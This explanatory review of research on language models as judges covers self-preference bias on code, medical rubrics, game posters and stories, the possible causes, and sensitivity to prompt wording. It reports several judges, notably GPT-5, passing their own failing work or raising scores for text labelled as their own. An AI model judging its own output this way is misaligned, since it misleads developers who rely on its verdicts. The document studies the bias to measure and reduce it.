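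According to the abstract, 51% of the examples in previous findings remained statistically significant. That figure is safer to quote than the paper's other headline figure, 89.6%, which is harder to interpret. The abstract seems to mean that the examples that remained significant account for 89.6% of all the self-preference measured, but the plain-language summary describes 89.6% as the share of reported instances without true self-preference. The paper's conclusion that only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeds the baseline fits the summary's description.

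The correction affected some models much more than others. On mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time, 5.1 points less often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own 54.1% of the time, and 20 points of that remained after the correction. A significant self-preference remained in 2 of the 11 models on mathematics, 7 on factual questions and 7 on code. On news summaries, the closest of these tasks to fiction, the older judges GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less often than those of other models.

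Subtracting the baseline can also hide a preference for a certain style. If the substitute author writes in a style the judge likes, the judge will favour both wrong answers for that reason, and the subtraction will cancel the effect. The result then measures only how much the judge prefers its own output to that of similar models, not whether its scores are fair to a human writer or to a model with a very different style.

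A June 2026 experiment on revision used a different control and found no sign of self-preference. Models from four families wrote drafts to instructions that code could check. When a draft broke an instruction, the researchers offered a fix that the code had confirmed to either the drafting model, still in its original conversation, or a fresh model without that history. The model then accepted or rejected the fix. Over 85 comparisons, drafting models rejected fixes 5.1 percentage points less often than fresh models did, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.9 points less often to 2.7 points more often. When drafting models did reject a fix, 97% of their stated reasons concerned flaws in the edit.

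A model can overrate its draft and still accept a good correction to it, so this result does not necessarily contradict that of Khullar and colleagues, whose models rated code as more correct in the conversation where they had written it. The revision experiment was also small, and the researchers caution that it cannot rule out effects of less than about 13 points. If the fresh reader was another copy of the model that wrote the draft, any bias toward its style would have affected writer and reader equally.

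### How often a judge passes its own failures

Pombal and colleagues used rubrics instead of pairs of answers. They had 12 models, most of them released in 2025, each judge the output of all 12. Judge J's overestimation rate on generator G, written O(J, G), is the share of G's failed rubrics that J marked as met.

A high rate on the judge's own output could just mean that the judge is lenient with everyone. The researchers therefore divided it by the judge's average rate on unrelated models, leaving out its own family:

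Self-preference ratio = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over unrelated generators

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is as likely to miss a failure in its own output as in output from other sources. A ratio of 2 means that it is twice as likely to miss one in its own.

The first test used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that code can check. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only Gemma 3 27B's (1.08) and Qwen3 235B's (1.30) were statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but it had broken only 32 instructions and wrongly passed itself on seven of them. If it had wrongly passed itself on five instead, its ratio would have been about 1.05.

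A very lenient judge cannot have a high ratio. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 1.03. Even if it had passed all of its own failures, the ratio would have been only 1.04. A ratio near 1 may therefore mean that the judge is fair or that it passes almost everything.

### How GPT-5 reached a ratio of 20

The second test used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The 12 models wrote programs for 177 problems, and the judges decided whether each program passed each of 5,685 unit tests. Eight of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. Six of the judges show how differently the ratio and the plain difference can behave:

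| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 16.6 | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 13.0 | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 15.7 | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.83 |

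GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each wrongly passed 38% of their own failures, but GPT-5's ratio is nearly 12 times as high because it wrongly passed only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. If that rate had been 4%, GPT-5's ratio would have been 9.5 instead of 20, with no change in how it judged itself. The ratio also depends on how the rates are averaged. The 1.9% is the mean of the separate rates for each unrelated model, and pooling all their failures would have raised GPT-5's ratio from 20 to 27.

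Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, has a ratio of only 1.34, but it overrated itself by more points than gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model with a ratio of 5.97. For a developer who wants to know how many broken levels a judge will let through, the overestimation rates are more useful than the ratios. GPT-5 still stands out on that measure, with a gap of 36 points.

GPT-5 had this gap even though it was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It failed only 337 tests and wrongly passed itself on 128 of them. Those 128 mistakes are about 0.2% of its roughly 68,000 verdicts, so they hardly affect its overall accuracy. High accuracy can therefore hide a strong bias if the judge is also a good generator.

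The published 95% interval for the ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow because it treats each test as independent evidence. Each problem has about 32 tests, so one faulty program can fail many of them at once, and a judge that makes one mistake about the program may wrongly mark them all as passed. The 337 failures could therefore come from a fairly small number of programs.

GPT-5's failures may also have been harder to spot. The models that were best at programming in the study mostly failed in ways that judges found difficult to detect. For example, gpt-oss-120B wrongly passed about 30% of GPT-5's failures but only 20% of its own. This could reflect a preference for a stronger related model, or GPT-5's faults could have been subtler.

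Pombal and colleagues tried to control for this in two ways. They first grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 on programs where the judges were right 50% to 70% of the time, 7 where they were right 70% to 80% of the time, and zero at 80% to 90%. This last group contained about a fifth of GPT-5's failures, and GPT-5 wrongly passed none of them, so its leniency appeared only where the faults were hard to see.

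They then compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. So part of the original ratio of 20 probably came from comparing GPT-5's subtle failures with weaker models' obvious ones, but a large gap remained. The control is imperfect because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one much easier to see than the other. It also does not show whether GPT-5 favors code because it wrote it or repeats, when judging, the misunderstanding that caused the fault.

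### Subjective rubrics

For a more subjective test, Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 rubrics written by people. The rubrics cover medical accuracy as well as matters such as tone. Code cannot determine whether a response meets these rubrics, so they used the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family, as the reference.

The ratios were closer to 1 than they were on code. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.54. It wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of those by unrelated models. Both Llama judges, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.90, wrongly passed their own failures less often than those by unrelated models.

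The choice of reference affects these results. If a judge belongs to the panel that defines the right answer, the panel will share some of that judge's bias. gpt-oss-120B was on the panel and had a ratio of 1.00. Without any OpenAI model on the panel, its ratio rose to 1.26, and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

On HealthBench, where scores are out of 100, a judge's bias towards a generator can be measured as the difference between the judge's score and the reference score, minus the judge's average leniency towards all 12 generators. By this measure, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points, more than any other judge gave it. A bonus of that size could change the order of two leading models whose scores are close.

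Gemma 3 4B gave itself the largest bonus, 10.9 points. This doesn't seem to come only from a failure to tell good answers from bad. A judge that gave all answers similar scores would overrate the worst generators most, but Gemma 3 4B gave bonuses of only 1.6 and 0.5 points to the two Llama models, which had lower reference scores than it did. Some of the 10.9 points still reflects a more general error, because six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B's answers, by 3 to 5 points.

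Self-preference was also stronger on rubrics about communication and emergency referrals than on most others, and slightly stronger on negative rubrics, which describe a fault and take points away when the judge marks them as met. The estimate for communication is very imprecise. Judging its own output multiplied a model's odds of a mistake by a factor about 6.5 times as large on communication rubrics as on rubrics without a theme, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.1 to 38. Communication is probably the closest of these topics to the style of a story, so a more precise estimate would be useful.

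### Which judging format shows the most self-preference?

Pombal and colleagues also had the nine open models judge the same IFEval answers in four ways: marking one rubric at a time, marking all the rubrics together, giving a single score, and comparing two answers. To make the formats comparable, they converted every result into a ranking of two answers. They then counted how often a judge gave a win or a tie to an answer that should have lost.

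Self-preference was clearly highest in pairwise comparison, where the judge sees its own answer beside another model's. Rubrics and direct assessment produced similar, lower levels. Scoring rubrics one at a time led to slightly more self-preference than scoring them all together.

The result for direct assessment may not carry over to games and stories. The judges had to report how many rubrics an answer met (such as "2/3"), which is much more definite than rating a story's originality from 1 to 5. A vaguer scale could leave more room for bias, but this experiment did not test one.

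When judges overrated their own answers on rubrics, they usually scored a loss as a tie rather than a win. Such ties made up 88% to 98% of these errors, depending on the judge. If a developer breaks ties at random, the worse output still has an even chance of reaching the player.

### GPT-4o and the game text of its students

The same questions arise in *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models*, where GPT-4o was both teacher and judge. The student model, DefameLM, writes propaganda posters for a medieval role-playing game, turning damaging information that the player collects about a rival into a comic smear. The researchers tested DefameLM at three levels of compression (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit), with 4-bit using the least memory.

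GPT-4o judged these posters and its own on seven criteria, and a poster passed only if it met all seven. The paper's first author then rated 400 posters, one from GPT-4o and one from each of the three versions of DefameLM for each of 100 prompts. To measure GPT-4o's leniency, the researchers divided the share of posters that the human rater failed by the share that GPT-4o failed. They did the same for Claude Sonnet 4, which had neither written any of the posters nor taught the models that did.

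| Author of the posters | Human-to-judge failure ratio, GPT-4o judging | Human-to-judge failure ratio, Claude Sonnet 4 judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 2.4 |
| DefameLM, 16-bit | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| DefameLM, 8-bit | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| DefameLM, 4-bit | 3.3 | 1.2 |

The researchers cite the steep fall in the GPT-4o column as evidence that GPT-4o's bias carries over only weakly to its students. They may be right, but the ratios are poor evidence for it.

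GPT-4o's ratio of 27 must rest on very few failures. It cannot refer to whole posters, because the annotator failed only 8 of GPT-4o's 100 posters, and the ratio would be 8 even if the judge had failed just one. The ratios may count each of the seven criteria separately, though the paper does not specify this. If so, GPT-4o might have marked one criterion as failed where the annotator marked 27, and a single extra failure would have cut the ratio to 13.5. GPT-5's ratio of 20 has the same problem, but it rests on far more data.

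The ratio would also fall if GPT-4o were equally lenient with everyone. A lenient judge fails only the worst posters. A good writer produces hardly any of these, but a stricter reader still finds some faults, so the ratio is high. A weak writer produces many posters bad enough for both to fail, so the ratio is lower.

The overall pass rates allow a rough test of this explanation. Suppose the quality of each author's posters follows a bell curve of the same width, and GPT-4o's pass mark is lower than the annotator's by the same amount for every author. The results for the 4-bit version put that amount at about 0.7 standard deviations. The other three rows then show how often GPT-4o should fail each author's posters if it applies the same standard to all of them.

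| Author of the posters | Annotator failed | GPT-4o should fail, if equally lenient with all | GPT-4o actually failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 1.8% | 2% |
| DefameLM, 16-bit | 20% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| DefameLM, 8-bit | 20% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| DefameLM, 4-bit | 47% | 22% (used to set the amount) | 22% |

The fit is close, so GPT-4o's overall verdicts can be explained without any special leniency towards its own posters. The test is only approximate, because GPT-4o's pass rates come from 360 prompts and the annotator's from 100, and the bell curve is an assumption. But Claude's ratio also halved, from 2.4 to 1.2, although Claude had no connection to any of the authors. A falling ratio is therefore not by itself a sign of self-preference.

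GPT-4o was lenient. Most of its disagreements with the annotator were over posters that it passed and the annotator failed, and its kappa with the annotator was 0.155, compared with 0.284 for Claude. On writing quality, it passed every poster, including those by the 4-bit version, while the annotator and Claude both marked some of them down. Part of Claude's advantage came from a better prompt. The researchers had removed an instruction to be a strict judge and explained that the text was medieval propaganda for a game. These changes brought Claude much closer to the annotator but moved GPT-4o's results by less than 2 points.

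The leniency matters to a developer whatever its cause, because DefameLM is meant to keep rewriting a poster until the judge passes it. GPT-4o passes 78 of every 100 posters by the 4-bit version and the annotator passed 53, so the annotator would reject at least 25 of those 78, or about a third.

One reader's standard is also a narrow basis for calling a judge biased, especially when the posters are supposed to be funny. More readers would help, but their ratings alone couldn't show whether GPT-4o favors its own students or passes posters too easily in general. Separating the two would require posters that readers rate as highly as DefameLM's but that come from a student of another teacher, such as Claude. If GPT-4o passed DefameLM's posters more often than the other student's, the difference would be a preference for its own student.

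## Why would a model favour its own text?

GPT-5 marked 38% of its own failed unit tests as passed. It may have recognised its own code and judged it more leniently, or it may have misread the programming problem the same way when writing the code and when judging it. A developer would want to know which, since hiding the author could prevent favouritism but would not correct a misreading. Researchers have also suggested that judges favour familiar text, favour models trained on their output, and respond to labels naming the author. Several of these causes may operate at once.

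### Recognising its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) propose the best-known explanation, which is that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. "Recognise" here means only that the model can pick out its own text more often than chance, whether or not it has any concept of itself.

In one study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model then saw one of its own summaries beside one by another author and was asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. The models also favoured their own work. When two models judged the same pairs, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so on some pairs each must have preferred its own.

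To test whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time, and their preference for their own summaries had risen roughly in proportion to their recognition. The researchers also trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The same linear relationship between recognition and preference held for these copies, so training didn't seem to raise self-preference unless it also raised recognition.

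This is better evidence than a correlation between models, because the researchers changed recognition themselves. But the training may have changed something else. Both prompts show an article and two summaries and ask for "1" or "2", so a model that has learned to choose its own summary may still choose it when asked which is better. The same habit would also explain why the other copies fall on the line, since a model trained to pick the longer summary might pick it whatever the question. The training certainly had side effects, because some of the trained models wrote "summaries" containing only the characters 1 and 2.

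The results for individual pairs are mixed too. If recognition drives preference, a model should prefer its own summary most strongly where it recognises it most confidently. After training on one set of articles, the Kendall's tau between recognition confidence and strength of preference rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as evidence for the causal claim, not proof of it. They also had no human ratings to show which preferences were undeserved.

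The cause could also run the other way, with a model claiming a text as its own because it thinks the text is good. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models that had to identify their own answer chose the one that seemed best to them.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found something similar in ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Given a text and a list of the ten possible authors, the models named the right one about one time in ten, no better than guessing. On texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated high-quality text with the same families. When asked only "did you write this?", they were right 72% of the time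 on the 500-word texts, while a model that always said no would have been right 90% of the time.

These failures don't rule out recognition. GPT-5 almost never claimed a text as its own, and in one case its stated reason was that it should not claim authorship without being certain, so a tendency to answer no could be hiding a real ability. Bai and colleagues also showed one text at a time, a format in which Panickssery's models did much worse than with pairs. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity in a small Llama 3 model that they could adjust to make it claim or disown a text. A judge's internal activity may therefore carry information about authorship that doesn't show in its answers.

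### Preferring familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a cause that doesn't require a model to recognise its own text. A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. If it also gives high marks to low-perplexity text when judging, it will favour its own text and any other text with similarly low perplexity.

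They compared eight judges with the human voters of Chatbot Arena, using pairs in which the judge had written one of the answers. Their measure is

Bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that voters did) − P(judge picks the rival's answer, given that voters did)

GPT-4 had the highest bias. Voters preferred its answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (94.5%). They preferred the rival's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 of them (42.4%). Its bias, the difference between these two rates, was 0.52. Part of that gap may come from careless votes. GPT-4 won 88% of these pairs, so random votes would make up a larger share of its losses than of its wins.

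The differences could be slight. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first wrote that it could not see the user's surroundings, then gave its list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 chose GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 chose its own.

Wataoka and colleagues then grouped pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity. Four of the six judges they could test chose the more familiar, lower-perplexity answer more often than voters did, and the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. They conclude that the bias is essentially a preference for familiar text.

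That conclusion has two problems. The six judges did not include GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. And one of the four, an open model called oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers, even though it favoured familiar text and its own answers were more familiar to it than others. Favouring familiar text is evidently not enough to produce self-preference. The original judges are also from 2023. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured familiar text in a later check, but they had written none of the answers, so that check could not measure self-preference.

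### Recognition, familiarity and length on the same data

In 2026 Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on the rubric verdicts described earlier, and added a third property, output length. They recalculated the self-preference ratio, where 1 again means no self-preference, within groups of similar outputs.

| Outputs compared | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Medical advice (HealthBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
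|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar quarter | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Judge says it wrote the output | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Judge says it did not | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.09 |
| Shortest quarter | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Longest quarter | 5.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |

(The length rows cover all 12 judges. The others cover the nine open models, so they leave out GPT-5 and the Claude models.)

If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio should fall to 1 when a judge's own outputs are compared with equally familiar outputs by other models. On code it stayed at 1.48, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.61, so familiarity does not seem to be the only cause there. On IFEval the ratio was not distinguishable from 1, and familiarity could account for the little self-preference there was. But the grouping is coarse, so even within the most familiar quarter, a judge's own outputs may be more familiar to it than other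 models' outputs. The less familiar quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be useful.

The recognition result on code is the strongest recent support for Panickssery's account, but it doesn't fully fit. A judge that fails to recognise its own program should treat it like any other model's, which would give a ratio of about 1. The ratio was 0.72, meaning that judges were harsher on their own unrecognised programs than on programs by unrelated models. This could be explained if judges tend to label code as their own when it looks correct and as someone else's when it looks wrong. How correct the code looks would then influence both the attribution and the verdict. To separate the effect of recognition from that of apparent correctness, researchers would have to make a program harder to recognise without making it look any better or worse.

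Self-preference on code also rose steeply with length. GPT-5's ratio of 20 probably contributes a good deal to the 5.32, but Pombal and colleagues' explanation, that longer outputs are harder to evaluate, is plausible. A judge that cannot check its own answer is more likely to rely on the same assumptions that produced it.

### Repeating its own mistakes

Suppose a model writes this level, in which D is a locked door and K is its key.

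```
#######
#S.D.E#
#.###.#
#...#K#
#######
```

The level can't be completed because the key is behind the door. But the model has misread D as a tile the player can walk on, so it counts four steps from the start to the exit and considers the level finished. When it judges the level in a new conversation, it makes the same mistake and passes it. It would do this even if it could not tell who wrote the level, and it would pass another model's level with the same fault.

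This can still look like self-preference. A generator tends to avoid the faults it can detect, so most of the faults left in its levels are ones it can't. Suppose that the model above always detects a walled-off exit but never a locked-door fault, and that nine of its ten broken levels have the door fault, compared with three of a rival's ten. As judge, it wrongly passes 90% of its own broken levels and 30% of the rival's. Its self-preference ratio is 3, even though it applied the same standard to both.

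*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

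The researchers then used each judge's own answers as the marking key. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it could not give credit for a right answer it had missed.

Under that method a judge must give itself 100%. If a judge and a rival each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and are both wrong on 12, they are both right on 72. The judge would mark the rival correct on those 72. If they chose the same wrong option on 60% of the 12, it would also mark about 7 of the rival's wrong answers as correct, for a total of 79. The judge would then score itself 21 points above an equally accurate rival without favouring its own answers.

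Real judges usually do better than that because they read the answer, and an explanation or a program can reveal a flaw that a multiple-choice letter cannot. But judges that read the text also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

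Pombal and colleagues found direct evidence on code that judges make the same mistakes. They selected 1,850 cases from unit tests that every generator had failed. The correct verdict was always "not met", so judges could agree beyond chance only by wrongly passing the same failures. Five judges from different families agreed beyond chance, with a modest Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15.

Errors that all models share cannot by themselves explain self-preference, since they would make a judge equally lenient with its rivals. Shared errors lead a judge to favour its own text only to the extent that it shares more errors with itself than with other models. The evaluator-quality baseline in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* removes part of this effect by substituting another model's wrong answer, but probably not all of it. The judge may notice the other model's error but miss the one in its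 own answer because it repeats the same misreading when judging.

The account also explains little about judgments of taste. There is no right answer to whether a plot is original, so a judge that overrates its own plots isn't repeating a mistake in this sense.

### Learning from the same text

Li and colleagues showed that a judge can favour text from another model if that model was trained on the judge's answers. Their later tests suggest how the judge's preference for its own text extends to the other model's text.

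Recognition is unlikely to explain the preference, because the judges could not identify their own students' answers. Shown one answer at a time, GPT-4o was right 41% of the time and Gemini 53%. The answers did carry traces of their teachers, since a small text classifier trained to tell whether a student had learned from GPT-4o, Gemini or Llama 3.3 was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

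To find out which traces mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers, changing their style, format or wording but keeping the meaning. With students of GPT and Gemini, changing the style reduced the bias from 17.5% to 9.0%, changing the format reduced it to 9.8%, and changing the wording reduced it to 11.2%. With students of Llama and Gemini, changing either the style or the format reduced it from 18.8% to about 14.5%, and changing the wording hardly reduced it at all. So the judges respond partly to surface features such as sentence rhythm and layout. Each rewrite changed only one kind of feature, so the experiment cannot show how much bias would remain if all three were changed.

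The training method also matters. Students trained to imitate the teacher's answers produced a bias of 23.6%. Students trained on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers written by other models produced a bias of 5.2%. If students were mainly picking up the teacher's opinions about quality, training on its choices should have passed on the bias at least as well. Students that saw four of the teacher's answers as examples, without any training, produced no bias in the teacher's favour.

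The bias was smallest on mathematics and larger on writing and programming, so it could well affect stories. But the main experiment has no human ratings, so it shows only that two judges disagree about each other's students. A teacher that rewards a student for using clear headings could be applying a sensible standard.

Shared training may also partly explain GPT-5's leniency. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrongly passed failing code from its relative gpt-oss-120B about 12 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. GPT-5 did not write that code, so self-recognition cannot explain this unless GPT-5 mistook the code for its own. Similar training could have given the two models the same style, the same misunderstandings or both.

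### Telling the judge who wrote it

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested what happens when only the label naming the author changes. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose ingredients for stories instead of writing them, which kept writing style out of the experiment. Each model made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence.

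Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. This figure leaves out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. In an analysis that included them and allowed each judge a different bias, the average self-preference was also not significant. The bias varied by about half a point between judges, so some may have favoured their own selections while others underrated theirs.

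For the label test, the researchers matched 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had already scored the two almost equally. The judge then scored every selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model", so half the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale. The selection's true source changed the score by only 0.02 points, which is not significant.

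All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but compared with their unlabelled scores, the change was not always in the same place. Five of them show the range:

| Judge | Change when labelled "your own selection" | Change when labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
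| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six of the ten judges followed Gemini's pattern of raising scores for work attributed to themselves and lowering scores for work attributed to another model. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work attributed to another model.

Only one of the two labels mentions a language model, so some of the penalty could come from a general bias against machine-made work rather than from ownership. A third label, such as "a human writer", would help to separate the two effects.

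The label also mattered for full-length text. Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. In the earlier summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own name, but only on one of the two sets of news articles. Khullar and colleagues found little effect when they told models who had written a piece of code. Labels may matter more when judges have no definite standard to check against, though no study here has tested the same judges on both kinds of task.

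### When the author is hidden

If a developer pastes a level or story into a fresh conversation without naming its author, the label effect can't occur. Recognition could still bias the judgement, but recent models have shown little ability to identify a single text as their own. Recognition is more plausible in a pairwise comparison, where the judge can contrast its own style with another. Pombal and colleagues also found the most self-preference in that format.

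Familiarity, shared training and repeated mistakes all predict that the bias will persist, because they depend only on the text and on what the judge has learned. When the judge is asked whether a level is playable, repeated mistakes are the most likely problem. A model that mistook the locked door for floor will probably do so again, and it will be just as wrong about another model's level with the same fault. For stories, familiarity and shared training predict that the judge will favour any text close to its own style, including text by models trained on its output and by related models. The evidence for stories is weaker, since it comes from chat answers, and the one experiment on story ingredients, which removed style, found no self-preference on average.

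## How much does the wording of the judging prompt change the verdict?

*Prompt sensitivity* is a change of verdict when the wording of the prompt changes but the question and the standard stay the same. A verdict can also change for other reasons. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge can give different answers to an identical prompt. A reworded prompt may also have changed the standard, for example by telling the judge to be strict, in which case the verdict ought to change.

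A developer cannot tell how many verdict changes come from rewording a prompt without also rerunning the original, because verdicts can vary between runs of the same prompt. Suppose a judge marks 100 stories as coherent or incoherent, and 14 verdicts differ under a reworded prompt. If 12 also differ when the developer reruns the original prompt, the rewording accounts for only about 2 of the 14, but if none differ, it accounts for all of them.

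### How often a judge disagrees with itself

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's most common verdict on that question. The median across questions was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions. When the judges gave numeric scores on a ten-point scale, a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, while the two answers' average scores differed by less than 0.4.

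Developers can reduce this noise by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature zero, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the rest to tiny arithmetic differences on the provider's computers. Shuffling the answers between trials in the main experiment may also have contributed. A judge that always picked the first answer would then appear to choose at random, and one question still had a rate of 50% at temperature zero.

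### JudgeSense

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measure the effect of rewording separately from this noise. They published a first version in April 2026, but withdrew it after reviewers found serious faults. It always listed the correct answer first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfectly stable, and one of its prompts reversed the meaning of "yes". The rebuilt version tests 25 judges on 880 items from four tasks:

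- Factuality: decide whether a statement is correct (250 items).
- Coherence: rate a summary from 1 to 5 (250 items).
- Relevance: pick the passage that better answers a query (250 items).
- Preference: pick the better of two responses (130 items).

Each task has five versions of its instruction, and each item uses two of them. One factuality pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict under both wordings:

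JSS = (1/N) × Σ δ(v<sub>A</sub>, v<sub>B</sub>)

N is the number of items, v<sub>A</sub> and v<sub>B</sub> are the verdicts under the two wordings, and δ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The score does not measure accuracy, because a judge that makes the same mistakes under both wordings still scores 1.

To account for the judge's own noise, Bellibatlu and colleagues also run each wording a second time and subtract:

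ΔJSS = JSS across two wordings − JSS for the same wording twice

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, repeated 99.8% of its coherence ratings when the prompt stayed the same and 79.2% when the wording changed, a drop of 20.6 percentage points.

The subtraction can understate the effect of wording if the judge is noisy. Suppose a judge calls a story coherent 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other. Two runs of the same wording will agree 52% of the time, and one run of each will agree 48% of the time. The wording changes the chance of a "coherent" verdict by 20 points, but the subtraction gives a difference of only 4. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. That rule excluded 11 of the 98 results.

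The table lists eight of the 25 judges. The last four columns show the agreement lost to rewording, in percentage points. A dash marks a result that is missing or too noisy to interpret.

| Judge | Coherence, same prompt twice | Coherence, two wordings | Coherence loss | Factuality loss | Preference loss | Relevance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | 6.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
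| Kimi K3 | 90.4% | 83.2% | 7.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 97.8% | 89.2% | 8.6 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.6% | 18.0 | 3.0 | – | 3.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8% | 79.2% | 20.6 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.6% | 68.8% | 29.8 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 66.8% | 33.2 | 11.4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.2% | 72.0% | – | 1.8 | – | −0.8 |

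DeepSeek V4 Pro disagreed with itself on a quarter of the summaries even when the wording stayed the same, so its loss of 2.2 points on coherence, the smallest among these judges, may not mean it is the most stable.

Across all judges with usable results, rewording the prompt led to an average loss of 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on factuality, 4.5 on preference and 3.4 on relevance. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss below 2 points as negligible. Models from the same company tend to behave alike, and after allowing for that, only the losses on coherence and factuality were clearly above 2 points.

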